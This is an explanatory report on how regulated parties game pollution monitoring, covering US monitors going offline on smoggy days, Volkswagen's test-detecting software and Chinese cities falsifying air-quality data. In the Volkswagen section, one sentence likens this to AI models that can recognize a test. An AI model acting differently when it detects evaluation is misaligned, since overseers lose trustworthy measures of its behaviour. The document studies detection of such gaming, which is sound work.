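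A monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station stopped working for 13 days in September 2013. Those days included the Bridgegate traffic jams, which New Jersey officials had deliberately caused at the George Washington Bridge. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined whether the same monitor tended to fail on other high-pollution days. They used 21 pollution alerts that the city issued between 2007 and 2014, which show when officials expected dirty air. The monitor normally collected 88 percent of its data, but on alert days the share fell by 28 percentage points.

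One monitor with 21 alerts could show such a pattern by chance. Mu and colleagues therefore repeatedly assigned the alerts to random dates and checked how often a drop as large appeared. They did the same for 1,359 monitors across the country and corrected for the false positives expected from so many tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to be flagged as suspicious if its county was already violating the standard.

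When Mu and colleagues presented these results to EPA, officials suggested an innocent explanation, that local staff might take a monitor offline for maintenance so that it would be ready for the coming pollution. The researchers reply that the monitors were offline during the peaks themselves, when such maintenance was supposed to have them running. They can't tell from their evidence what anyone intended, but the missing days bias the average either way. Using readings from nearby monitors, they estimated that PM2.5 exceeded 15 µg/m3 on 23 percent of the missing days at suspicious monitors.

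The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later compared pollution on days when monitors were on with days when they were off, using 1,187 PM2.5 sites across the national network between 2014 and 2020. Estimated pollution was about 4 percent higher on the off days at sites that sample daily, and about 9 percent higher at sites that sample every third day. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

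This hardly matches Zou's finding of a clear gap for the six-day schedule and almost none for the three-day one. The two analyses cover different periods and also differ in quality. The Inspector General's estimate did not adjust for season, weather, wildfires or differences between places. If monitors in dirty areas break down more often, for example, the air will look worse when monitors are off even if no one is responding to them. The pollution estimates also came from a model that uses readings from ground monitors, so they are not fully independent of those monitors. The Inspector General's office acknowledges that several of these problems may make its figures inaccurate.

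A second analysis compared each site only with itself. Of 423 sites monitored intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when the monitor was off, and only 17 when it was on. Among 609 sites monitored daily, the two groups were about equal, at 22 and 24. The imbalance at intermittent sites is hard to attribute to chance, and is as expected if polluters responded to the monitoring schedule. At 31 of the 173 sites with dirtier air on off days, including the missing pollution would have changed the reading from meeting the standard to violating it.

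EPA reported that its own analyses did not support these findings, but it did not share those analyses with the EPA Office of Inspector General. In 2022, an EPA office had found that 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites were offline disproportionately often on high-pollution days, with no such pattern across the network. This fits a small number of problem monitors, which routine checks would probably miss. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, for example, EPA reviewed about 20 data points in detail. The Bay Area agency submits roughly 446,000 data points for PM2.5 alone over the three years that such an audit covers.

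EPA nevertheless accepted both of the watchdog's recommendations. It agreed to build a tool that screens for suspicious monitors, and in December 2024 it stopped publishing the sampling calendar. In the Federal News Network interview *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand, who worked on the evaluation, said it had found no sign of malicious behavior. He was concerned that someone could use the schedule to plan maintenance for days when they expected dirty air.

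### Visits from investors

Factories may want to impress investors as well as regulators. Investors often tour Chinese factories before they buy or sell shares, and companies listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange have to disclose these visits. In *Under the Spotlight*, Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026) matched 30,948 visits between 2012 and 2019 with daily estimates of PM2.5 around 2,366 company sites. They took the pollution within one kilometer of a site and subtracted the pollution one to three kilometers away, which removes most of the effect of weather and citywide smog.

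On the day of a visit, this local excess was 16 percent lower than average. It began to fall two days before the visit and was back to normal two days after. The researchers found no similar drop at the company's other sites, or when investors met the company online. The effect was stronger in heavily polluting industries. Satellite measurements of heat showed no matching fall in activity, so Wei and colleagues think the factories ran their pollution controls harder instead of stopping production.

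The 16 percent drop is small in absolute terms. The excess averaged only 0.093 µg/m3 and fell by 0.015, while total PM2.5 at these sites averaged almost 50 µg/m3, so the change was about 0.03 percent of the pollution in the air. With millions of daily observations, a study can detect an effect this small, but it can also mistake small errors in the model that produced the estimates for a real effect. A company may also invite investors on days when it has no dirty work planned. The timing makes a deliberate cleanup plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the American calendar provides.

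### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Plants and officials can adjust to a measurement only if they know when it will happen. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect when they were being tested. Regulators tested new models in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software could use such readings to recognize a test because, on rollers, the speeds follow the official pattern and the driver doesn't need to steer.

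When these inputs matched the test, the software kept the emission controls fully working. At other times it made them less effective, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. More frequent or more precise laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. AI models that can recognize a test raise a similar difficulty.

In 2014, Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the excess.

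High emissions on the road were not enough to prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models until it explained the high emissions.

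That month, EPA told manufacturers that it would look for such software by testing cars under additional driving patterns and conditions. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. Cars had to pass this test on public roads, carrying portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. At first, their NOx emissions on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The rules also set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers still know some conditions in which a reading won't count.

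### What unpredictable and continuous measurement can fix

Surprise sampling changes a plant's incentives. Suppose that running cleanly for a day costs a plant 10, and that a dirty sample brings a penalty F. If the plant knows the sampling schedule, it runs cleanly on sampling days when F is more than 10, and never on other days. If the regulator instead samples one day in six at random, the expected penalty for a dirty day is F/6, so the plant runs cleanly every day if F is more than 60 and never if F is less.

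| Sampling schedule | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day, known in advance | Clean one day in six, record looks clean | Clean one day in six, record looks clean |
| One day in six, at random | Never clean, record shows it | Clean every day |
| Every day | Clean every day | Clean every day |

With the same number of samples and a penalty of 100, the random schedule produces six times as many clean days as the known one. With a penalty of 50, the random schedule produces no clean days, because the expected cost of a dirty day is only 8.3, but the regulator still gets an accurate record and can see that the penalty is too low. The example shows only the direction of the incentives, because real counties face penalties based on averages over several years and many polluters share one monitor.

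Random sampling is hard to organize because technicians have to visit each filter monitor, and irregular visits at short notice cost more than a regular round. A regulator could draw up a secret random calendar once a year, but the local agencies that run the monitors would still need to know the dates, and Zou doubts that the calendar would stay hidden from local polluters. EPA's decision to stop publishing its calendar has the same weakness. If the monitors keep to a fixed cycle, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest.

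Continuous monitors measure all the time rather than on scheduled days, and they now cost less per year than filter monitors. In the early 1990s, EPA put the annual cost of a particle monitor at about $21,000 for sampling every sixth day and $41,000 for sampling every day. By January 2025, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a continuous monitor cost an average of $22,456 a year and a filter monitor $41,151, because the continuous one doesn't need a technician to collect every sample. Continuous monitors still cost more to buy. The share of American PM2.5 sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023.

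Even when measurement is continuous, officials can influence the record by taking a monitor offline or concentrating the cleanup near it. Live data can also help a polluter. In 2017, Texas gave a company access to five-minute readings from a nearby monitor, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep the readings down. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

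Regulators can reduce the incentive to leave out data by filling in missing readings. Mu and colleagues propose estimating them from monitors within 20 miles. Their method explained 81 percent of the variation in known PM2.5 readings, but only 39 percent of the missing readings had a monitor close enough to use. In some cases where too much data is missing, EPA can already substitute a site's highest reported values. If EPA did this for every missing day, an agency would gain nothing by switching a monitor off, but it would also be penalized when a monitor broke down by accident.

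None of these measures replaces a penalty. The Chinese power plants turned their scrubbers off again even though automatic monitors nearby were sending hourly readings to the central government.

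## How did researchers show that Chinese cities falsified air-quality data?

Before China's air-quality monitoring network became automatic, mostly in 2013 and 2014, the central government relied on unchecked readings from the cities. For most cities and years, researchers had no other ground measurements to compare with the official ones, so they looked for patterns in the reported numbers that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

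### The blue-sky-day target

From June 2000, the environment ministry published a daily Air Pollution Index (API) for 42 cities, rising to 86 by 2007. Each city averaged its stations' readings over the 24 hours from noon to noon. It then converted the averages for PM10, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide into scores from 0 to 500, and the highest score, usually the one for PM10, became the day's API. A PM10 average of 150 µg/m3 gave an API of 100, and around that level a change of 2 µg/m3 changed the API by one point.

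A day with an Air Pollution Index (API) of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the number of these days affected how the central government graded a city. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) describes an annual assessment of 113 key cities in which air quality counted for 20 points, a fifth of the environmental grade. Between 2006 and 2010, a city received all 20 points if more than 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days, none if fewer than 30 percent were, and a proportional score in between. Within that range, one more blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. A city could gain that tenth by reducing a day's PM10 from 151 to 150 micrograms per cubic metre, but reducing it from 300 to 200 earned nothing because the day was still over the limit.

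Cities could also compete for the title of "national environmental protection model city". From 2003, at least 80 percent of the days in a year had to be blue-sky days for a city to win, and from 2007 at least 85 percent. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012) wrote that they knew of no city that had ever lost the title.

### How the test works

A city's daily PM10 average depends on thousands of sources and on the weather. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that wind, rain and humidity account for 40 percent of its variation. Officials can't control the average precisely enough to hit an exact number, so a histogram of unfalsified readings should change gradually across the cutoff, with about as many days at 99 as at 101.

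An official who lowers the readings that narrowly miss the target changes this shape. The table shows one year in an invented city. In the last column, officials have lowered the readings to 100 or slightly less on 16 of the 22 days that measured between 101 and 105.

| API | Days, honest reports | Days, altered reports |
|---|---|---|
| 86–90 | 28 | 28 |
| 91–95 | 26 | 26 |
| 96–100 | 24 | 40 |
| 101–105 | 22 | 6 |
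| 106–110 | 20 | 20 |
| 111–115 | 18 | 18 |

The altered column has a surplus just below the cutoff and a shortage just above it. To measure the break, researchers use a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. They fit one curve to the histogram below the cutoff and another to the histogram above it, then compare the heights of the two curves where they meet the cutoff. If f₋ is the height on the lower side and f₊ the height on the upper side, the size of the break is

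θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.

With honest data, θ should be close to zero. A value of −0.69 means that days just above the cutoff are half as common as days just below it. A rough estimate that uses only the two bins next to the cutoff instead of the curves gives a θ of −0.09 in the honest column and −1.90 in the altered one. The last step is to calculate how large a break chance alone could produce with that number of days.

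The API formula can create breaks even when cities report honestly. Below 50 points, each point covers 1 µg/m3 of PM10, and above 50 it covers 2, so the number of days should jump at 51. Chen and colleagues found this jump, from 1,408 days at 50 to 2,034 at 51. The PM10 formula doesn't change at 100, but the SO2 formula does. Both research teams therefore ran the test on PM10 concentrations, either alongside the index or instead of it.

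### What the readings showed

The first evidence came from *Seeing Through the Smog*, in which Andrews compared the number of days each city reported an API of 96 to 100 with the number at 101 to 105. In 2007, Chengdu reported 52 days in the lower band and none in the upper one, Xi'an 48 and none, and Beijing 57 and 5. In 2000, Xi'an had reported 21 and 20. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as Chengdu's, but Andrews listed the most lopsided cities, so these counts don't show how common the practice was. When asked whether Beijing was manipulating its tally, a deputy director of the city's environmental bureau replied that it used "the most advanced scientific equipment in the world". Even if that was true, someone could have changed the readings afterwards.

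Chen and colleagues examined 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. These cities reported an API of 99 on 1,367 days, 100 on 1,005 days and 101 on 509 days. In the PM10 data, days just above the cutoff were about 53 percent as common as days just below it. The ratio was 60 percent before 2003 and 50 percent in the four years after the government introduced the numerical target for model cities. It was 43 percent in model cities and 58 percent elsewhere.

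The researchers also checked whether the pattern was stronger where officials were under more pressure. A city that needs 292 blue-sky days and has had 237 by September 30 must achieve them on 60 percent of the remaining days, while a city that has had 283 needs them on only 10 percent. Among cities in the year they won the title, those under the greater pressure were 6.2 percentage points more likely to report a PM10 level just below the cutoff on a given day in the last quarter, and 3 points less likely to report one just above it. Both differences are in the direction falsification would produce, but their sizes can't be taken literally, because readings just above the cutoff made up only 2.28 percent of all days and could not have fallen by 3 points. The estimate also rests on at most six cities, because only six in the sample won the title once the target was in force.

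Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They found a significant break in PM10 readings at the cutoff in 61 cities, or 55 percent of those they could test. Chance alone would have produced breaks in five or six. The 61 included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. When the researchers tested for breaks at 100 or 200 µg/m3 instead, where officials had nothing to gain from altering the readings, they found almost none.

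The test also flagged 26 cities for SO2, which is harder to explain because SO2 was responsible for only about 9 percent of the days that missed the target. Some cities may have altered their data for both pollutants, or the test may flag somewhat more cities than it should.

Ghanem and Zhang compared 13 pairs of neighboring cities, each pair within one province, to find out when cities altered their data. They matched days on which both cities had the same visibility, wind, temperature and rain, according to weather stations whose staff had no stake in the results. If the air was equally dirty, the two cities should have reported similar air-quality indexes. In nine pairs they did not, mostly on days with little wind and good visibility. The researchers infer that still air left pollution above the target, while a clear view kept residents from doubting a good report.

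This second method can't identify which city in a pair altered its data, and it assumes that two cities with the same visibility are equally polluted. The assumption is weakest on clear days, because the weather stations recorded no distances beyond 7 or 10 miles. Visibility in two cities could reach that limit even if their pollution levels differed.

### How many days did cities alter?

A statistically significant break shows that something is wrong near the cutoff, but even a highly significant break may involve few days. *Turning a Blind Eye?*, a working paper by Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018), estimates how many days were altered. The researchers assumed that officials altered only days with readings between 135 and 180 µg/m3, since the public would notice larger lies in a figure published daily. They fitted a flexible curve to all the other days and used it to predict how many days should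 have met the target. If a city reports 300 blue-sky days and the curve implies 290, the method counts 10 days as altered, or 3.3 percent of the reported blue-sky days.

The published version of *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing altered its data on about 208 days over the decade. These days made up between 4 and 16.8 percent of the city's reported blue-sky days in individual years. The other cities averaged about 94 altered days over the ten years, and the highest total was 396.

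The researchers also tested whether 48 characteristics of the cities' mayors and Communist Party secretaries predicted altered data. The only one that did was whether the party secretary, the more powerful of the two officials, had attended an elite university. In the working paper, having such a secretary was associated with about 2.4 more altered days a year, compared with an average of 8.5. Ghanem and colleagues suggest that these officials had better prospects of promotion and so more to gain from good numbers. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and elite graduates may have differed in other ways, such as their political connections.

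### What the test misses

The break test detects only falsification aimed at the cutoff. Ghanem and Zhang give the example of a city that subtracts 50 µg/m3 from every reading. This shifts the whole histogram to the left but leaves it smooth, so the city passes the test. They consider undetectable methods unlikely, arguing that officials would need to know the distribution of readings for the whole period in advance. But officials could subtract a constant, or routinely leave out the dirtiest hours, without knowing that distribution.

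Cities can also make their air look cleaner by moving the monitors, which may leave no break in the data. Beijing stopped using two stations in heavy-traffic areas in 2006, and in 2008 it added three beyond the sixth ring road, far from the center. The city reported 286 blue-sky days in 2010. In an article for Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, Andrews calculated that there would have been about 71 fewer if the city had kept its original stations.

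The falsification that the test can detect is also small. A typical city altered about nine days a year by the 2020 estimate. Even if officials cut each of those days from 180 to 150 µg/m3, the city's annual average would fall by less than 1 µg/m3. The test therefore shows that the count of blue-sky days was unreliable, but not whether the averages were. Greenstone and colleagues raised this problem and later estimated total underreporting from the jump in readings when monitors became automatic.

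The extra days below the cutoff may also have an innocent explanation. Officials told Ghanem and Zhang that some cities temporarily closed factories or required cleaner fuel to reach their targets, which really does lower pollution. Ghanem and Zhang argue that these measures should produce a rounded hump rather than a sharp break, because the weather would still push some days slightly over the cutoff. Their argument is convincing for measures that a city plans days ahead, but less so for a last-minute cut. Suppose a city is heading for an average of 154 µg/m3 at nine in the morning, three hours before the reporting day ends. It can still reach 150 if those three hours are 32 µg/m3 cleaner than expected. If officials managed this often enough, the data would show the same break as if they had changed the numbers. This would be difficult, though, and it is hard to believe that Chengdu managed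 it every time in 2007.

Real pollution cuts should in principle show up in satellite data as well as in official reports. Chen and colleagues found no break in satellite-measured aerosol optical depth (AOD), even on days with an air pollution index (API) between 80 and 120. This is weaker evidence of falsification than it seems, because AOD follows ground-level PM10 only loosely, and even a genuine break in PM10 would probably look smooth from space. The satellite comparison is more useful for showing that the official index still carried real information about which days and cities were dirtier, since across all days a 10 percent higher API went with roughly 4 percent higher AOD.

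Officials can also learn to falsify data in ways the test doesn't detect. Time magazine reported that the share of days when Beijing's readings were just below the cutoff fell after the early allegations, and that it was unclear whether the data had become more accurate or "merely better gamed".

### The embassy's monitor

Beijing residents could question the official figures more directly, using readings from the US embassy. The embassy installed a monitor in 2008 to advise its staff before the Olympics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China's own assessments* (2011), it then decided that diplomatic rules on health and security risks required it to publish the readings. It posted them on Twitter every hour. In November 2010, a reading passed 500 for the first time and the feed labelled the air "crazy bad", a phrase a programmer had left in the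 software.

During two days of thick smog in the autumn of 2011, the city rated the pollution "slight" while the embassy rated it "hazardous", according to the news report *Beijing vows better pollution data after smog anger* (2011). Over a longer period, Beijing reported good or excellent air almost 80 percent of the time, while the embassy recorded unhealthy air on more than 80 percent of days.

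That contrast does not prove falsification, because both sets of readings could have been accurate. As Inter Press Service pointed out, the embassy measured PM2.5 and the city reported PM10. The embassy also had only one monitor, while the city averaged readings from many, and the American scale uses harsher words. An index of 151 to 200 was "unhealthy" on the American scale and "lightly polluted" on the Chinese one. But the embassy's readings were independent and appeared within the hour, while the official index covered a day that had already ended.

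In July 2009, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official complained that the readings from the US embassy in Beijing were causing "confusion", and in June 2012 another official warned the embassy to stop publishing them. By then the city was posting its own hourly PM2.5 readings, but 24 hours late, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *China to US embassy Stop telling people how bad the air is*. The embassy continued, and American consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang began publishing readings too. Greenstone and colleagues credit these readings with prompting China to change its reporting. In 2012, the government added PM2.5 to its air standards and ordered cities to connect their monitors to a national network that would send every reading to the central government in real time.

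## What happened when China's air monitors began reporting automatically?

Greenstone and colleagues collected the dates on which 123 cities connected their monitors to the national network, and found that reported PM10 jumped by about 35 µg/m3 when they connected. Satellite data showed no matching change in air pollution. The falsification previously detected around the blue-sky cutoff would have lowered a typical city's annual average by less than 1 µg/m3. If the jump measures what officials had been hiding, most of the hidden pollution was in readings away from the cutoff, where the threshold tests could not detect it.

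### What automation consisted of

The government expected the new network to cost more than 2 billion yuan. Most of the money went to instruments for measuring PM2.5, carbon monoxide and ozone, which the old index had left out. The PM10 instruments and measurement method stayed the same, so new equipment that reads higher can't explain the jump in reported PM10.

Before automation, staff at local environmental bureaus gathered the data by hand, and local governments appointed the heads of those bureaus, as Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *From Fog to Smog*. Under the new system, stations sent their readings straight to the environment ministry, which published them every hour on its website, so officials could no longer look at a full day's readings before deciding what to report. Phone apps and private websites copied the readings from the ministry's site.

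The ministry could also compare readings from neighboring stations. If they differed too much, the system triggered an alert and the central government could investigate. An official who wanted to lower one station's readings without attracting attention would have had to lower the neighboring stations' readings too.

Finally, the government tightened the rules on how much data an average needs:

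| PM10 average | Minimum data before | Minimum data after |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| Monthly | 5 days | 27 days |
| Annual | 60 days | 324 days |

On a day with PM10 at 80 µg/m3 for 12 hours and 160 for the other 12, the old rule let an official leave out the 12 dirtier hours and report 80 instead of the true average of 120. Under the new rule, leaving out the four dirtiest hours lowers the average only to 112.

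### How the researchers measured the jump

The government told cities to automate in three waves: 74 by January 1, 2013, another 116 by January 1, 2014, and the remaining 177 by November 2014. Stations in the last wave were new and had no earlier readings, so Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 stations in 60 cities from the first wave and 63 from the second. According to Barwick and colleagues, a city's wave depended mainly on its administrative status, such as being a provincial capital, which the government had settled long before. This makes it unlikely that cities went first because their pollution was about to rise.

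The main method is a regression discontinuity at each city's switch date. In simplified form, the equation is

reading = station average + month effect + weather effect + trend + β·A + error,

where A is 0 before the switch and 1 from that day on, and the trend may have a different slope on each side. The month effect removes the usual seasonal pattern, and β is the jump. The main estimate uses readings from up to 263 days on either side of the switch and gives more weight to those closest to it.

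The dates come from news reports and may contain errors. Barwick and colleagues searched news media and city yearbooks for similar dates and called the result "fuzzy information at best". Wrong dates would probably make the jump look smaller, because they would put some automatic readings in the "before" period or some manual readings in the "after" period.

Greenstone and colleagues ran the same analysis on PM10 and on AOD, the satellite measure of particles. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

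| Cities | Jump in reported PM10 (µg/m3) | Jump in AOD |
|---|---|---|
| All, without adjustments | 34.7 (10.7) | 0.065 (0.044) |
| All, adjusted for station, month and weather | 34.9 (5.8) | −0.005 (0.021) |
| First wave | 27.5 (9.8) | 0.026 (0.031) |
| Second wave | 64.7 (9.9) | −0.030 (0.029) |
| Cities that switched on their deadline | 57.1 (8.6) | −0.003 (0.025) |

### What the 35 percent means

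The headline increase of 35 percent is easy to misread because it is the jump of 34.9 µg/m3 divided by the average reading after automation, 99.5 µg/m3. Measured against the average of about 84 µg/m3 that the cities reported before automation, the jump is about 42 percent. Similarly, if a city reports 65 one day and 100 the next because it has stopped hiding pollution, its reports have risen by 54 percent, but it had been hiding 35 percent of the true level.

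The researchers also estimated what the cities should have reported before the switch. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict monthly PM10 from AOD, weather, location and month, using only data from after automation. It explained 81 percent of the variation in data held back from training. For the months before automation, its estimates averaged 24.4 µg/m3 above the reported levels, a correction of 29 percent.

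The correction is probably smaller than the jump because it averages over all seasons, while most cities switched to automatic reporting on January 1, when pollution is near its peak. Suppose officials always report 70 percent of the true level. They would hide 60 µg/m3 in a winter month when the true level is 200, but only 24 in a summer month when it is 80. A jump measured in January would therefore overstate the average gap for the year.

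The correction is therefore the better guide to what residents breathed in 2011 or 2012. It assumes that AOD, weather and PM10 were related in the same way before automation as after it, so it would be less accurate if the mix of particles changed over those years.

### How long the increase lasted

In the published article, Greenstone and colleagues describe the increase as "immediate and lasting." To show that it lasted, they compared stations that switched to automatic reporting on January 1, 2013 with the nearest stations in cities that switched a year later. The table shows how much more reported PM10 rose at the stations that switched first than at the comparison stations, relative to the last two months before the first switch. The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates.

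| Months after the switch | Extra reported PM10 (µg/m3) | Extra reported PM10 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 45.6 | 27 |
| 3–4 | 32.5 | 38 |
| 5–6 | 29.0 | 34 |
| 7–12 | 15.8 | 27 |

The increase in micrograms shrinks as winter ends, but the percentage increase stays fairly steady, which is consistent with cities having hidden a roughly constant share of their pollution. The last row is the least certain, because its estimate in micrograms is not statistically significant and its percentage is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence is stronger for an immediate rise than for one that persisted in full for a year.

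### Could winter haze explain the jump?

The study covers 654 stations, but much of its evidence comes from changes in air quality around two dates, because 84 of the 123 cities made the switch on one of the two January deadlines. The first deadline coincided with one of the worst episodes of haze on record, so even accurate monitors would have shown a rise in pollution that month. *Extreme haze pollution in Beijing during January 2013* reports monthly average PM2.5 above 225 µg/m3 in northern China and weather that was unusually favorable to haze. Dialogue Earth's *How did China's air pollution get this bad?* reports that 33 of the 74 cities that began publishing PM2.5 readings on New Year's Day recorded levels above 300 within two weeks.

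The adjustments in the main analysis don't fully solve this problem. The month effect removes only what is normal for January, so anything unusual about January 2013 remains. The weather adjustment covers temperature, rain, humidity and wind, none of which jumped clearly at the switch, but other conditions can also trap pollution near the ground.

The second wave of stations, which automated a year later, offers better evidence that the haze of January 2013 did not cause the jump in reported PM10. The second wave's jump was more than twice as large as the first's, 65 µg/m3 against 28, whereas the first wave's should have been larger if haze were the cause. Haze also spreads over whole regions, so neighboring stations that had not yet automated stood in much the same air, yet their reported PM10 rose far less.

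The satellite data support the same conclusion. Across all cities, the adjusted estimate is consistent with an increase in AOD of at most about 0.04, compared with an average of roughly 0.55. If PM10 had really risen by 35 µg/m3 from its earlier average of 84, the old pollution index would have risen by about 26 percent. Chen and colleagues found that a 10 percent higher index went with roughly 4 percent higher AOD, so AOD should have risen by about 0.06. This rough calculation suggests that the satellites would have detected a real change of that size. For the first wave alone, the AOD estimate is too imprecise to rule out such a change.

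The satellite check is also limited because satellites can measure AOD only under a clear sky. A NASA image of northeastern China from January 14, 2013 shows extensive haze mixed with low clouds and fog, so the satellites may have missed some of the dirtiest days. The monitors at American diplomatic missions worked in any weather, and Greenstone and colleagues found no significant jump in their readings either, but these monitors covered only five cities.

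Stagnant air traps sulfur dioxide (SO2) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2) along with particles, so weather that raised PM10 should have raised both gases too. Officials had little reason to falsify readings for either gas, because PM10 determined the pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. If they had been falsifying the data, reported PM10 should have risen much more than the two gases after automation. Reported SO2 did not change significantly. Reported NO2 rose by 3.0 parts per billion, which the working paper describes as 6 percent. Its summary statistics give an average of 20 to 23 parts per billion, so the increase looks closer to 14 percent.

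The 14 percent increase in NO2 could mean that officials had been underreporting that gas too. It could also mean that the air was somewhat dirtier after the switch, in which case part of the PM10 jump was real. But even if true PM10 also rose by 14 percent, that would account for less than half of the jump. Haze may have affected the size of the estimate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole jump.

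### Could cities have chosen a convenient date?

The government set deadlines for switching to automatic reporting but let cities switch earlier. About half of the first-wave cities and 14 percent of the second-wave cities did so. A city that had been falsifying its data could have timed its switch for a season when its air was getting cleaner, so that the fall in actual pollution would hide the rise in reported pollution when the falsification stopped.

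Choosing a date this way would make the measured jump too small, so it can't explain the jump. Consistent with this, the jump was 57 µg/m3 instead of 35 among the 84 cities that switched exactly on their deadline, and so probably did not pick a date to hide anything. Cities with honest data may also have been readier to switch early, which would produce the same difference.

Restricting the analysis to deadline cities removes the cities that chose their date, but it leaves only cities that switched on January 1, which makes the study more dependent on the weather around two New Years. The comparison between neighboring stations addresses both problems because it uses only deadline cities and compares them over the same months.

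### Missing readings and stricter rules

Some cities stopped reporting while they installed and tested their new instruments. Of the 123 cities, 49 had no PM10 readings for more than two months before the switch. A regression discontinuity depends on readings close to the switch. If a city's data end in October and resume in January, the researcher has to extend the October trend through the two months when heating begins and pollution rises. The researcher can easily mistake that rise for a jump at the switch.

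Greenstone and colleagues report that their overall results held with or without the cities that had a gap in reporting. For the city-by-city estimates, they relied mainly on the 74 cities without a gap. Of the cities with one, they dropped five that had reported nothing for more than six months, which left 44. Where they could still estimate a jump at the switch to automatic reporting, they did so, and 10 of these cities showed a significant increase. For the rest, they compared January to June 2013 with the same months of 2014. They counted 13 cities as having manipulated their data because average PM10 was at least 35 µg/m3 higher in the second year. Comparing the same months avoids seasonal differences, but it probably understates the change in places that suffered the haze of January 2013, because the "before" period was unusually dirty.

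The new completeness rules could also have raised the reported averages, because an average based on 20 hours can be higher than one based on 12 even if nobody altered a number. The researchers repeated the analysis for stations that had already reported on most days in the year before the switch. Where no more than 10 percent of the readings were missing, the jump was 55.5 µg/m3. As they allowed more missing readings, up to 30 percent, the estimates ranged from 26.7 to 36.6 µg/m3, and all were statistically significant.

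This shows that missing days did not create the jump, but it doesn't rule out missing hours. A station could have a PM10 figure for every day of the year, each based on only the cleanest 12 hours. In the example with levels of 80 and 160, dropping hours hides a third of the true average, about as much as the whole jump. We can't tell from the study how much of the underreporting came from omitting hours and how much from changing numbers. But omissions lower an average only if they fall mainly on the dirty hours, which random faults would not do. The objection therefore raises more doubt about how officials lowered the readings than about whether they did.

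### Did the readings become more plausible?

Daily PM10 readings varied more after the switch to automatic reporting, as expected if officials had been smoothing or capping the data. Their standard deviation within a month rose by 42 percent. At one station in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, PM10 had stayed around 11 µg/m3, which would be remarkably clean air for a Chinese city. After the switch, the readings were several times higher and changed with the day and season. At a station in Shijiazhuang, in the north, they went from roughly 100 to between 200 and 800. The researchers picked these extreme cases as illustrations, but they also show a station in Beijing and one in the southern city of Beihai where the switch made no visible difference.

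The clustering below official cutoffs also disappeared. Greenstone and colleagues tested the automatic readings at seven cutoffs of the new air-quality index, including the 150 µg/m3 level that had defined a blue-sky day, and found no break in the distribution at any of them.

Satellite data give more ambiguous evidence that the official readings improved. The weather-adjusted correlation between monthly PM10 readings and satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth (AOD) rose from 0.22 before automation to 0.41 after. Much of this increase may have come from more accurate comparisons between cities, since places that had underreported pollution no longer looked cleaner than they were. When the researchers compared only different months at the same station, the correlation barely changed, from 0.120 to 0.121. They note that AOD varies little over time in one place, which makes improvement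 hard to detect this way, but the satellite evidence for better month-to-month data is still weak.

A separate team, Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), reproduced the study's results from the original data in *Replication*. They then rebuilt the weather variables using additional stations and still found the jump in PM10. They found no jump in AOD in the full sample, and only one too small to matter in one subsample.

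### Which cities had underreported most?

The jump varied widely between cities. Among the 74 cities with complete enough data, Greenstone and colleagues found a positive jump in more than 70 percent and a statistically significant one in 33 cities. If no city had underreported, chance would have produced about two significant increases. But so many cities switched on the same day that a single spell of regional haze could have produced significant increases in several of them.

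The average jump in these cities was 28.2 µg/m3 in the published version, or roughly 30 percent of the post-automation mean, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Twelve cities had jumps above 75 µg/m3. In the working paper, an average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates was only 17.1 µg/m3, so a few very large and uncertain jumps pull up the simple average. After adding the 44 cities with gaps in their data, the researchers classified 56 of 118 cities as having manipulated their readings.

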